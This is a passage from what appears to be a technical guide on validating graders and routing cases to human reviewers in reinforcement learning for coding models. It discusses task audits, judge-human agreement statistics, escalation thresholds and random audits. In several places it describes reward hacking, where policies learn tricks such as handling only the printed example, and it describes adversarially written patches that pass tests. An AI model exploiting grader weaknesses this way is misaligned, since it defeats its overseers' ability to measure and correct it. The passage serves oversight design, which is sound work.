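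People can help judge whether an alternative fix is a fair reading of the issue, which running the code cannot settle. Two researchers on Zhang and colleagues' team, working without seeing the models' verdicts, confirmed that 33 of 45 flagged assertions demanded something the task left open. The engineers who worked with Dan and colleagues rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, so automatically deleting every flagged task would have removed many sound ones.

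The team could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Run the tests several times on the original code and on the reference fix, and set aside tasks whose results are wrong or vary between runs.
2. Have language models write both unusual correct fixes and deliberately bad patches, and run the tests on all of them.
3. Give each flagged task to at least two maintainers. They read the issue, tests and reference fix before they see the reason for the flag, and a senior maintainer settles disagreements.
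4. Give maintainers a random sample of unflagged tasks as well, to estimate what the automated search missed.
5. Repair or remove each faulty task, then check the repair.

The fourth step fills the gap in OpenAI's audit. If maintainers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unflagged tasks are faulty, provided the maintainers would recognise a fault. If 5% were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty tasks only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60).

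Under Dan and colleagues' rule for repairing tasks, the instructions must state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, without explaining how the fix implements it. For example, if a hidden test accepts only one wording of the warning about malformed files, the team can add that wording to the issue. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, adding one sentence raised the untrained policy's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

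Someone who already knows the answer may not notice that an edited instruction is still unclear. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. They accepted the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

Low test coverage is harder to repair. The engineers generally did not write new tests, and the project discarded 33 of the 34 tasks in this category. Even after the repair work, which took 23 engineers 404 hours, Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Language models also judged the patches in that check, but each wrong patch failed an additional test that the reference fix passed. Vetting can remove many faults, but the remaining tests may still accept bad work.

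### Comparing the grader with reviewers

Sound tasks do not guarantee a reliable grader. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, which the tests would not measure however well the issue was written. The team therefore needs to see how the grader scores the policy's actual work.

To test the grader, the team should sample outputs from the current policy on held-out tasks, which nobody used to write the judge's instructions or adjust the rubric. Otherwise, the team may have already fitted the grader to the test cases. The outputs should come from the current policy because those from an older model or from people may contain different mistakes from the ones that appear in training.

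Several reviewers then judge each output without seeing the grader's score, each other's verdicts or the name of the model. Blinding is rarely perfect. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from files, but experts could still have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Several reviewers are necessary because a grader's agreement with people has to be compared with how often people agree with each other. A grader that agrees with reviewers 70% of the time is poor if the reviewers agree with each other 95% of the time, but good if they agree 71% of the time. The rate of agreement between reviewers is often called the human ceiling, though a grader can exceed it.

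GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, shows how to make this comparison. Experts in each occupation compared a model's deliverable with one made by a professional, and a typical comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader to make the same choice. Each verdict had the value 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was better and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement as

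agreement = average of (1 − |first verdict − second verdict|)

Two identical verdicts score 1, a tie against a clear preference scores 0.5, and two opposite choices score 0. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, while experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

The five-point gap is larger than it seems on a scale from 0 to 100%, because a grader that chose at random would score 50% on this measure. The grader scored 15.7 points above that level and the experts 20.8, so the grader's margin over random choice was about three-quarters of the experts'.

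The grader was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less well with experts when it judged capable OpenAI models than the average suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own responses. This matters for training because a developer that trains a policy and grades it with a related model would be relying on the grader where its agreement with experts is weaker.

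The grader also could not handle 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which required internet access or programming languages it could not run, and the 65.7% excludes them. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing averages does not establish how close a judge must come to the human level. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge represents a group of reviewers about as well as one of the group's own members does.

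1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For each case, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining reviewers, and how closely the set-aside reviewer matches them.
3. Calculate the share of cases on which the judge does at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the reviewer's share minus an allowance called epsilon. The allowance reflects the extra cost and effort of human review.
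5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The judge's winning rate is the share of reviewers against whom it succeeds, and it passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose a judge and three maintainers review 100 patches, and the team compares the judge with the first maintainer by how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 12 patches, the first maintainer does on 14, and the remaining 74 are ties. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well on 86% of patches and the maintainer on 88%. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the judge wins if there is enough evidence that its true share is less than 15 points below the maintainer's. Its deficit is 2 points with a standard error of about 5, so it wins even though it did slightly worse.

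The test can be lenient when experts disagree, because it counts a patch as a tie whenever the other two maintainers split on it. If a sample has many such patches, the judge and the maintainer will look similar whether or not the judge handles difficult patches well.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 cases. Their test works best when the same people review the same cases, which is hard to arrange if each maintainer knows only one project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need reviewers to share cases. It repeatedly draws panels of human verdicts, replaces one verdict in each panel with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a permitted amount. About 100 cases are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real settings tested.

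*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied Calderon and colleagues' test to German law exams, using 45 selected solutions to 15 problems. For each problem, one solution came from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers from a group of five marked each solution without knowing its origin. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric.

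On average, the judge's marks differed from the reviewers' mean by only 0.01 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest human marks for a solution were typically about 24 points apart. The judge's winning rate was 0.60 on human-written solutions, enough to replace a reviewer under the test, but 0.00 on model-written ones. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on the model-written solutions.

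The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Small samples also make the test harder to pass, so the 0.00 may partly reflect a lack of data. But the main judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only model-written work, so a team should give the lower correlation more weight.

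### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Some LLM judges appear to agree with human experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tested an LLM judge on research reports that an automated system had produced from AI-generated ideas. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five to compare each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

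This result is mathematically possible if experts make independent mistakes. Suppose one report in each pair really is better and each expert identifies it 70% of the time. Two experts would then agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A judge that identified the better report 95% of the time would agree with an individual expert 68% of the time. Artiles and colleagues observed these same two agreement rates, so their results are consistent with a judge that is much more accurate than any one expert.

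These figures could also mean that the experts share a mild preference for something superficial, such as a confident style, and that the judge follows it more consistently than they do. Agreement alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is also only ten pairs, and the judge's 68% has a confidence interval from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

When reviewers agree barely more often than they would by chance, a team should first make their verdicts more reliable, because a grader that matches unreliable verdicts may still be a poor source of reward. The team can give reviewers more time, clarify the criteria or ask a senior reviewer to explain the disagreements.

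### Deciding how to use the grader

The team should decide separately for each kind of case. Suppose three maintainers judge 210 patches from the current policy, 70 of each kind, with these invented results:

| Kind of task | Maintainers agree with each other | Tests agree with maintainers | Bad patches among those that pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug with one defined output | 93% | 91% | 6% | Use the tests alone |
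| Change code that other parts use | 89% | 76% | 27% | Use the tests with escalation |
| Reorganise existing code | 84% | 58% | 45% | Do not use the tests as reward |

When a row has 70 patches, an agreement rate near 75% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The team would need more patches to distinguish 76% from 80%, but it can see that the tests perform much worse on the third kind of task than on the first.

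Using a grader alone is reasonable when it does about as well as another reviewer, few bad outputs pass, and reviewers see no pattern in its mistakes. The team should look at the mistakes as well as the rates, because six bad patches with different faults are less worrying than six that all exploit the example printed in the issue.

Escalating doubtful cases to human reviewers works when the team can recognise those cases without already knowing the right verdict. For example, a program can tell whether a patch changes code that other parts of the codebase use, so the system can send passing patches of that kind to a maintainer. If bad patches look like all the others, the team has no such rule, and having people review a few random patches will leave most of the wrong rewards in place.

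The tests are unsuitable as a reward for the third kind of task because nearly half of the patches that pass them are bad. The team can still use them to reject code that does not run. The maintainers mostly agree with each other, so their judgments could serve as the standard for a different grader. Until the team has that grader, it can leave those tasks out of training.

### Why average agreement does not show resistance to optimization

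A grader can match the human ceiling at the start of a run and do badly later. The validation sample contains only outputs the policy produced when the sample was taken, and training can lead the policy to produce more outputs that exploit the grader's mistakes.

Rare tricks are easy to miss before training. If a trick appears in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example. A training run of 256,000 rollouts would produce about 256 examples even if the trick never became more common.

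Errors are more dangerous in a grader than in a group of reviewers with the same average error rate. A fixed test or judge tends to make the same mistake whenever the same trick appears, which consistently rewards the policy for learning it. Different reviewers tend to make different mistakes, so a trick that gets past one may not get past the next.

How good a grader appears also depends on the strength of the model trying to get past it. With the same tests and instructions, the stronger of Rajan's two attacking models succeeded on more than twice as many tasks. A policy that improves during training may likewise find weaknesses it could not find at the start.

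The team should therefore add a harder check to the random sample. For a test suite, the team can prompt the strongest available model to write bad patches that pass. For a judge that gives graded scores, the team can generate many outputs per task, select the highest-scoring ones and have reviewers rate them blind alongside randomly chosen outputs. If reviewers don't prefer the top-scoring outputs, optimizing further for the score is unlikely to improve the work. A good result makes the grader safer to use at the start of a run, but thousands of training updates will expose its weaknesses more thoroughly than either check.

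## Choosing which cases go to a reviewer

In the team's validation results, maintainers rejected 6% of the passing patches that fixed a well-defined bug and 27% of those that changed code used by other parts of the project. The tests report only pass or fail, so they can't identify the bad patches within either group. To decide which patches a maintainer should read, the team needs to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the time a review would take, and estimate how likely each score is to be wrong.

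### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the grader's verdict on a case is wrong, E the cost of an error that nobody catches, and R the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict costs p × E on average. Sending the case to a reviewer who is always right costs R. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × E > R, which is the same as p > R / E

If a review costs $25 and an undetected error costs $250, a patch should go to a reviewer when its chance of being bad is above 25 / 250, or 10%. Accepting a patch with a 6% chance of being bad costs $15 on average, which is less than a review. Accepting one with a 27% chance costs $67.50 on average, so a maintainer should review it. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) credit this way of setting a threshold to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001) in *JEV-as-a-Judge*.

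The rule saves more when the team can tell which cases are more likely to be bad. For example, suppose a team has 1,000 passing patches that change shared code, 270 of them bad, and some signal divides them into 500 with a 4% chance of being bad, 300 with a 30% chance and 200 with an 80% chance.

| Policy | Reviews | Undetected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 270 | $67,500 |
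| Review 500 at random | 500 | 135 | $46,250 |
| Review the 500 above the threshold | 500 | 20 | $17,500 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $25,000 |

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch 80% of the grader's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct verdicts, review is worth its cost when 0.8pE − 0.02(1 − p)E > R. With the same costs, this raises the threshold for p from 10% to about 15%. False accepts and false rejects can have different costs. If a false reject costs only $100, a failed patch needs a 25% chance of being good for review to be worth a maintainer's time.

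### What an error costs in training

The $250 is the least reliable number in this calculation, because the harm from a grader's error in training depends on what the policy learns from it. When a company acts on a grader's verdict only once, the harm is limited to the effects of that decision.

If a random timing fault makes the tests pass a bad patch, the error mostly averages out with other random errors. It might cost less than a dollar, so a $25 review would be a waste even if the team knew the patch was bad. But a trick such as handling only the example printed in the issue can spread as training rewards it. If the trick would eventually force the team to discard a $20,000 training run, and one review would expose it in time, a patch is worth reviewing when the probability that it uses the trick exceeds 25 / 20,000, or about 0.1%.

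Nobody knows in advance which kind of error a given patch contains, but the team can choose cases better by estimating the value of reviewing a pattern instead of a single rollout. It can group patches that share an unusual feature, have a maintainer read a few from each group, and fix the tests if the feature turns out to be a trick for passing them. Most of the value of the review then comes from the repaired tests.

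Whether a pass is worth reviewing also depends on the other rollouts on the same task. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an update that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. If a bad patch is the only one of eight to pass, its adjusted reward is 1 − 0 = 1. If six of the other seven also pass, it is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. The same false accept has seven times as much weight in the update in the first case, so a lone pass is worth reviewing at a lower probability of error.

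Li and colleagues let a cheap grader decide as many cases as possible, provided that overall accuracy stays within two percentage points of a stronger judge's. They therefore don't need to estimate how much an error matters. A team that cannot estimate E could set a tolerance the same way, but a tolerance counts all errors equally, so it ignores the difference between a timing fault and a trick.

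### Signals that a grader may be wrong

The threshold is useful only if the team can estimate p for each case. Four signals can help with this estimate, but all of them can miss wrong scores that the grader gives with high confidence.

#### Stated confidence

An LLM judge can give a percentage confidence with its verdict. Other graders return a probability for each permitted answer, and the highest probability is used as the confidence. Jev, a commercial "decision model" from the company TypeSafe, works this way and writes no text. Li and colleagues compared its verdicts with the labels of 4,850 cases from three benchmarks. Jev was right on 55% of cases when its confidence was below 0.6, and on 98% when its confidence was 1. Its error rate was 5.3% at a confidence of 0.9 or more and 32.3% below that. A team with a 10% error threshold could reasonably have sent the cases below 0.9 to a reviewer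 and accepted Jev's verdicts on the rest.

A confidence of 0.9 may not mean a 10% chance of error. Li and colleagues tried a standard method of rescaling Jev's probabilities to match its real error rates, which helped on one benchmark but made things worse on the other two. It is safer to have reviewers label a sample of the team's own cases and measure the error rate within each band of confidence.

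An error rate measured on one set of cases may not hold for another. Li and colleagues also gave Jev pairs of answers in which the worse answer was written more elaborately. At stated confidences from 0.9 to 0.95, Jev chose wrongly on 26 of 151 such pairs (17%), compared with 7 of 136 (5%) when the two answers had the same style. With a 10% limit on errors, the same confidence range would therefore be acceptable for the same-style pairs but not for the others.

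Jev did worst on general responses with no reference text to check them against. It agreed with human labels on only 53.5% of them, with an average confidence of 0.91. Confidence scores are commonly evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Jev's AUROC on these responses was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would have helped choose which verdicts to review. The two other models in that comparison, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, were also near chance and even more confident.

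#### Spread over repeated gradings

The team can grade the same work several times and see whether the verdict changes. If a judge passes a patch in 7 of 10 gradings, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. Repeating an identical request may reveal little. Jev changed no verdicts in 96 identical repeats, but rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 verdicts. A stable test suite gives the same verdict every time, whether that verdict is right or wrong.

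Changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the two answers a judge compares, is more informative. Li and colleagues reversed the order in 1,850 pairs. Jev changed 95 verdicts, but 92 of those had come with a confidence below 0.9, so the reversal exposed few doubtful cases that its confidence had not already flagged. For Gemini 3 Flash, 64% of the changed verdicts had come with a confidence of 0.9 or more. For a judge like that, grading again in reverse order can expose doubtful cases that its stated confidence misses, though not mistakes it makes in both orders.

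#### Disagreement between graders

Two or more different graders can score the same work, with a reviewer deciding the cases where they disagree. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) tested an automated version of this in *Codifying the Judge*. A language model wrote small scoring programs based on different criteria, the programs voted on which of two answers was better, and an LLM judge decided the uncertain pairs. Split votes were a better guide to which pairs to send to the judge than the length of the question or the answers. With OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the judge, the combination was about 5 points more accurate than the judge alone and handled cases 2.9 times as fast.

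Disagreement is informative to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. Suppose two graders each give the wrong pass/fail verdict on 10% of cases:

| | Errors are independent | Second grader repeats 80% of the first one's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which they disagree | 18% | 4% |
| First grader's errors among those cases | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that a shared verdict is wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

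When the graders make some of the same errors, a reviewer who reads only their disagreements misses four-fifths of the first grader's mistakes, even though the lower rate of disagreement looks reassuring.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found even more overlap on confident errors, which matter most here. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, three LLM judges from different companies repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The team should therefore look for graders that work differently, such as tests and an LLM judge, and use maintainers' verdicts to check how many errors they share.

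#### A model trained to predict the grader's mistakes

Another model can combine several signals into one estimate of p. Reviewers label a set of the grader's verdicts as right or wrong, and the model learns which combinations of signals tend to accompany errors. It can also use features of the work itself, such as whether a patch changes shared code.

A model trained to predict a grader's errors needs enough labelled errors to learn from, and it may miss kinds of error that were not in its training data. It also cannot use information that its inputs lack, so if a grader is equally confident when right and when wrong, the predictor needs some other feature to tell the two apart. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, trained a predictor on seven signals from a small decision model, Kev-4B. The predictor's AUROC on new cases ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 across benchmarks, compared with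 0.63 to 0.72 for a simple sum of confidence signals.

### Evidence on escalation to people

Content moderators face the same choice as the team, since an LLM can label most posts but people can check only some of its decisions. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to predict when a moderation LLM would be wrong. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the LLM's stated confidence, and whether it had called the case inconclusive.

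One test used about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini on English texts, 150 of them wrong. The predictor sent 148 decisions to review, and about 105 of these were errors, judging by the published scores. A simpler rule, which escalated a decision when the model's two most probable answers had similar probabilities, sent 331, including about 117 errors. The predictor found almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews.

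Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut the cost from $127 with no review to $38, but their formula appears to credit each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost again. Crediting each caught error once gives a cost of about $118 with the predictor. The saving is small because they priced a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. At that price, review saves money only when more than about 64% of the reviewed decisions are errors, and only about 71% of the escalated decisions were.

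The same selections look much better at the hypothetical team's prices:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Cost at $25 a review and $250 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | $37,500 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 45 | $14,950 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 33 | $16,525 |
| Review everything | 900 | 0 | $22,500 |

Both forms of escalation now cost less than half as much as no review, and the simple rule does nearly as well as the predictor. When reviews are cheap relative to errors, unnecessary reviews matter less, so a team may not need to build a predictor.

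These figures assume perfect reviewers, because the experiment used existing labels as the outcome of review. The predictor was also less dependable on a second dataset, of short videos in 12 languages. There it ranked GPT-4o-mini's errors better than the simple rule did (AUROC 0.89 versus 0.84), but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors worse (0.68 versus 0.75).

Bachar and colleagues also had the LLM report whether a case was inconclusive because evidence was missing or because the moderation policy did not cover it. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the others to improve the policy. Likewise, if a fact is missing, the software team could send the patch to someone who knows the project's plans, and if the standard is unclear, the team could revise the rubric.

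### Evidence on escalation to a stronger model

Most routing experiments send doubtful cases to a more expensive model. They test whether a signal can identify the cases that need a second opinion, but not how well people would judge those cases.

Xu and colleagues tested this during reinforcement learning. Their reward model compares two answers and measures how much the pair differs from its training data. Unfamiliar pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower judge that reasons before it answers. They did not escalate pairs just because they were close calls, since a stronger judge cannot settle a question on which people's preferences are split. Similarly, when experts disagree about a patch, asking a maintainer for one more opinion may not resolve the doubt.

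On RM-Bench, a benchmark on which style can mislead a grader, the reward model alone was 68.0% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Xu and colleagues compared their method with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

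They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with these rewards. With about 18% of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1, the trained model won 29.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing. The model improved much less than grading accuracy did. On MT-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, random routing did slightly better when the smallest share of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1.

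Unfamiliar pairs also took longer to judge. At the highest escalation rate on RM-Bench, the whole evaluation took 3,007 seconds, compared with 2,615 when the same number of pairs was chosen at random for the judge. Doubtful patches may well take maintainers longer too, so the team should estimate R from escalated cases rather than average ones.

How many cases need escalating depends heavily on the first grader. Subramanian tested several decision models as the first grader, with Claude Opus 5.5 grading the cases they escalated. On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows instructions, Kev-4B had to escalate 80% of items to come within one point of Opus's accuracy. Jev escalated 10% and reached 90.7%, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. Jev makes fewer errors than Kev-4B on this benchmark, and its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. If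 maintainers replaced Opus as the second grader, they would review 800 of every 1,000 cases with Kev-4B and 100 with Jev. At $25 per review, the difference is $17,500.

Even a good first-stage grader may have to escalate most cases when the task is hard. On JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work through mathematics, logic or code, Jev escalated 60% of items and still scored about two points below Opus. Li and colleagues similarly found that, with GPT-6 as the second stage, Jev escalated 25% of ordinary preference pairs but 65% of pairs from JudgeBench.

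A stronger model costs less than a person, but it may repeat the first grader's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tried combining decision models with LLM judges. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best combination was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. They measured errors against human labels, so a reviewer who applied the same standard as the original raters would have corrected mistakes that the second model repeated. This is a reason to save some of the maintainers' time for cases on which all the graders agree.

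### Why some reviews must be drawn at random

A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. Subramanian set a threshold for Jev using a small sample of RewardBench 2, a benchmark of four-way choices, and Jev then escalated none of the test items. Kev-4B's threshold escalated 16% and left accuracy 17 points below Opus's. Li and colleagues chose a threshold for escalating from Jev to GPT-5.6 using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the two models together were 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone.

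Li and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a threshold that keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the loss within tolerance. With about 100 labelled cases, this cut the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite *Trust or Escalate*, a method by Jung and colleagues that uses a calibration set to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. Both methods allow for the small labelled sample, but they assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and a policy in training keeps changing the cases.

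Escalating the grader's low-confidence cases may steer training in a bad direction. Reviewers correct the rewards in those cases, so the wrong rewards that remain come mostly from confident errors. Training then favours work that the grader misjudges with high confidence. If reviewers read only low-confidence cases, they will never see these errors, and a model trained on their verdicts to predict grader errors will not learn to catch them either.

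The remedy is to give every case some chance of review, whatever the grader's confidence. Suppose an LLM judge attaches a confidence to each of 10,000 patches that pass the tests. Maintainers review all 1,000 patches below the confidence threshold, plus a random 2% of the other 9,000:

| | Patches | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the confidence threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
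| Above the confidence threshold | 9,000 | 180 | 7 | 350 |

Each randomly chosen patch stands for 50 patches, so the seven errors found among them suggest about 350 errors in the confident group, compared with 300 in the doubtful group. The estimated error rate for all patches is therefore 650 / 10,000, or 6.5%. Dividing the errors found by the number of reviews would give 307 / 1,180, or 26%, which is too high because maintainers reviewed a larger share of the doubtful patches. The estimated rate in the confident group is 3.9%, below the 10% at which review is worthwhile, so the threshold is still sound.

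Later in training, reviewers might still find 300 errors in 1,000 doubtful cases, but now find 27 errors in 180 randomly chosen confident cases. The error rate among confident cases is then about 15%, and the old threshold is letting through patches that the cost rule would send to a maintainer. Only the random reviews reveal this change, and the number needed depends on how small a rise the team wants to detect.

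The random reviews can also show what to do next. If the new errors lie just above the confidence threshold, the team can raise the threshold. This worked for Li and colleagues on the pairs with misleading style. Jev was wrong on only 5 of 354 pairs at a confidence of 0.99 or more, but the stricter threshold meant escalating 76% of pairs. If errors are as common at the highest confidence as at the lowest, confidence no longer indicates which grades are likely to be wrong, and the team has to repair or replace the grader.

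The team should choose the random cases before anyone sees the grader's confidence, and mix them with the escalated ones so that maintainers do not know which patches were escalated. A maintainer who knows a patch was escalated may look harder for faults. The verdicts on the random cases can also help train a new grader. Ye and Benton found no benefit in picking out especially informative samples for that purpose.

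## Collecting judgments and measuring their consistency

After choosing which patches to review, the team has to turn a maintainer's assessment of each one into a record that training can use. Ideally, that record depends on the patch and hardly at all on who reviewed it. The questions the team asks and what reviewers know when they answer both affect how much the record varies between reviewers.

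### Forms of judgment

A maintainer can judge a patch in several ways, and each gives the team different information.

| Form | What the team learns | Time on top of reading | Consistency between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether the patch is good enough, but not by how much | Very little | Falls if some reviewers are stricter than others |
| Comparison of two outputs | Which is better, but not whether either is acceptable | Very little, but there are two outputs to read | Unaffected by overall strictness, but low when the outputs are close |
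| Numerical score | The order of the outputs and roughly how far apart they are | Little | Falls if reviewers use the scale differently |
| Rubric items | Which requirements the work meets | Grows with the number of items | High for factual items, lower for matters of degree |
| Written critique | What is wrong, and why | The most | Hard to measure, because two critiques can name different real faults |

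A maintainer may need half an hour to understand a patch but only a few seconds to reject it, so it makes sense to ask for more than one form of judgment after each reading. OpenAI does this in Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, they compare four responses, note at least three points on which the responses meet or miss the expected behaviour, and score each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

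If a reviewer gives four responses different scores, the scores rank the responses and give six pairwise comparisons. Making the six comparisons separately would require twelve readings instead of four. The six results are not independent, because a reviewer who misreads one response can get all three of its comparisons wrong. If two reviewers give different scores and also summarise the user's request differently, their scores probably differ because they understood the task differently.

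A score reflects only what reviewers considered. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that Project Lily's contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. A score of 7 from them is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

Asking reviewers to score more factors adds little information if their scores all follow one overall impression. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors of safety and quality. They concluded that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk more than they distinguished between the factors.

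A sensible form for the software team has fields for a verdict, the main reason for it and the lines of code that decided it. When a maintainer reads several patches for the same issue, the form can also include a ranking, because the training update compares rollouts on the same task.

### From training to adjudication

Reviewers need practice on difficult cases before their judgments are used. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) describe how four legal experts wrote guidelines for judging whether passages from a human-rights case support its outcome. The experts labelled three pilot decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this with four more decisions, then two, then three. One result was a more precise definition of when a passage "supports" a conclusion.

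The maintainers could practise on a patch that fixes the missing table row but duplicates a helper function, and on one that rewrites the whole file reader. The team should leave these practice cases out of its agreement figures, since the maintainers have already discussed them.

During the real reviews, the team should show maintainers the issue, the repository and the project's plans, which they need to reach a verdict. It should hide anything that hints at someone else's verdict, including the grader's score, other reviewers' opinions, the model's name and the reason for selecting the patch. Maintainers normally see test results, but someone who knows that every test passed may look less carefully for bugs. The team can reveal the results after the first verdict and let the maintainer revise it.

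The same order works for AI-written analysis, and the engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro followed it. If the team records both the first and the revised verdicts, it can measure whether the analysis helps. For example, if maintainers change 30 verdicts after reading the analysis, and a senior maintainer finds 21 of the changes were improvements and 9 were mistakes, the result is a net gain of 12 correct verdicts.

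Maintainers should also record how confident they are in each verdict. Low confidence from both reviewers suggests that the case is difficult or the standard unclear, whereas confident but opposite verdicts suggest that the reviewers are applying different standards.

In the last step, adjudication, a senior maintainer reads the conflicting verdicts and reasons, with reviewers' names removed, and decides the case. If the decision relies on a rule missing from the guidelines, the team adds that rule. The team also keeps the original verdicts because it needs them to measure how often reviewers agree when they work alone.

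### Measuring agreement among several reviewers

Kappa compares two raters. With three or more, a team can calculate kappa for every pair and take the average, but this works poorly if different maintainers review different patches. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of reviewers and tolerates missing verdicts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three maintainers each judge ten patches:

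| Verdicts on the patch | Number of patches | Pairs of reviewers who disagree, per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Three accept | 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Two accept, one rejects | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| One accepts, two reject | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Three reject | 2 | 0 of 3 |

Six of the 30 pairs disagree, so observed disagreement is 0.20. The maintainers gave 20 acceptances and 10 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 20 × 10 / (30 × 29), or about 0.46. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.46, or about 0.57. For numerical scores, alpha usually uses the squared difference between two scores, so a 4 against a 5 adds much less disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

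Another measure for scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose differences between patches contribute a variance of 1.0, differences in how strict maintainers are contribute 0.5, and everything else contributes 0.5. The ICC is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50. A second version leaves out the variance from strictness and gives 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67.

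The right version depends on who scores which rollouts. If one maintainer scores all eight rollouts on a task, that maintainer's strictness cancels out when the update subtracts the rollouts' average score. If different maintainers score different rollouts, a rollout can earn a higher reward just because a lenient maintainer scored it, so the team should use the lower figure.

Averaging the scores of k reviewers raises an ICC of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). An ICC of 0.30 for one reviewer becomes 0.56 for the average of three and 0.81 for the average of ten. The formula assumes that the reviewers' scores differ only by independent noise.

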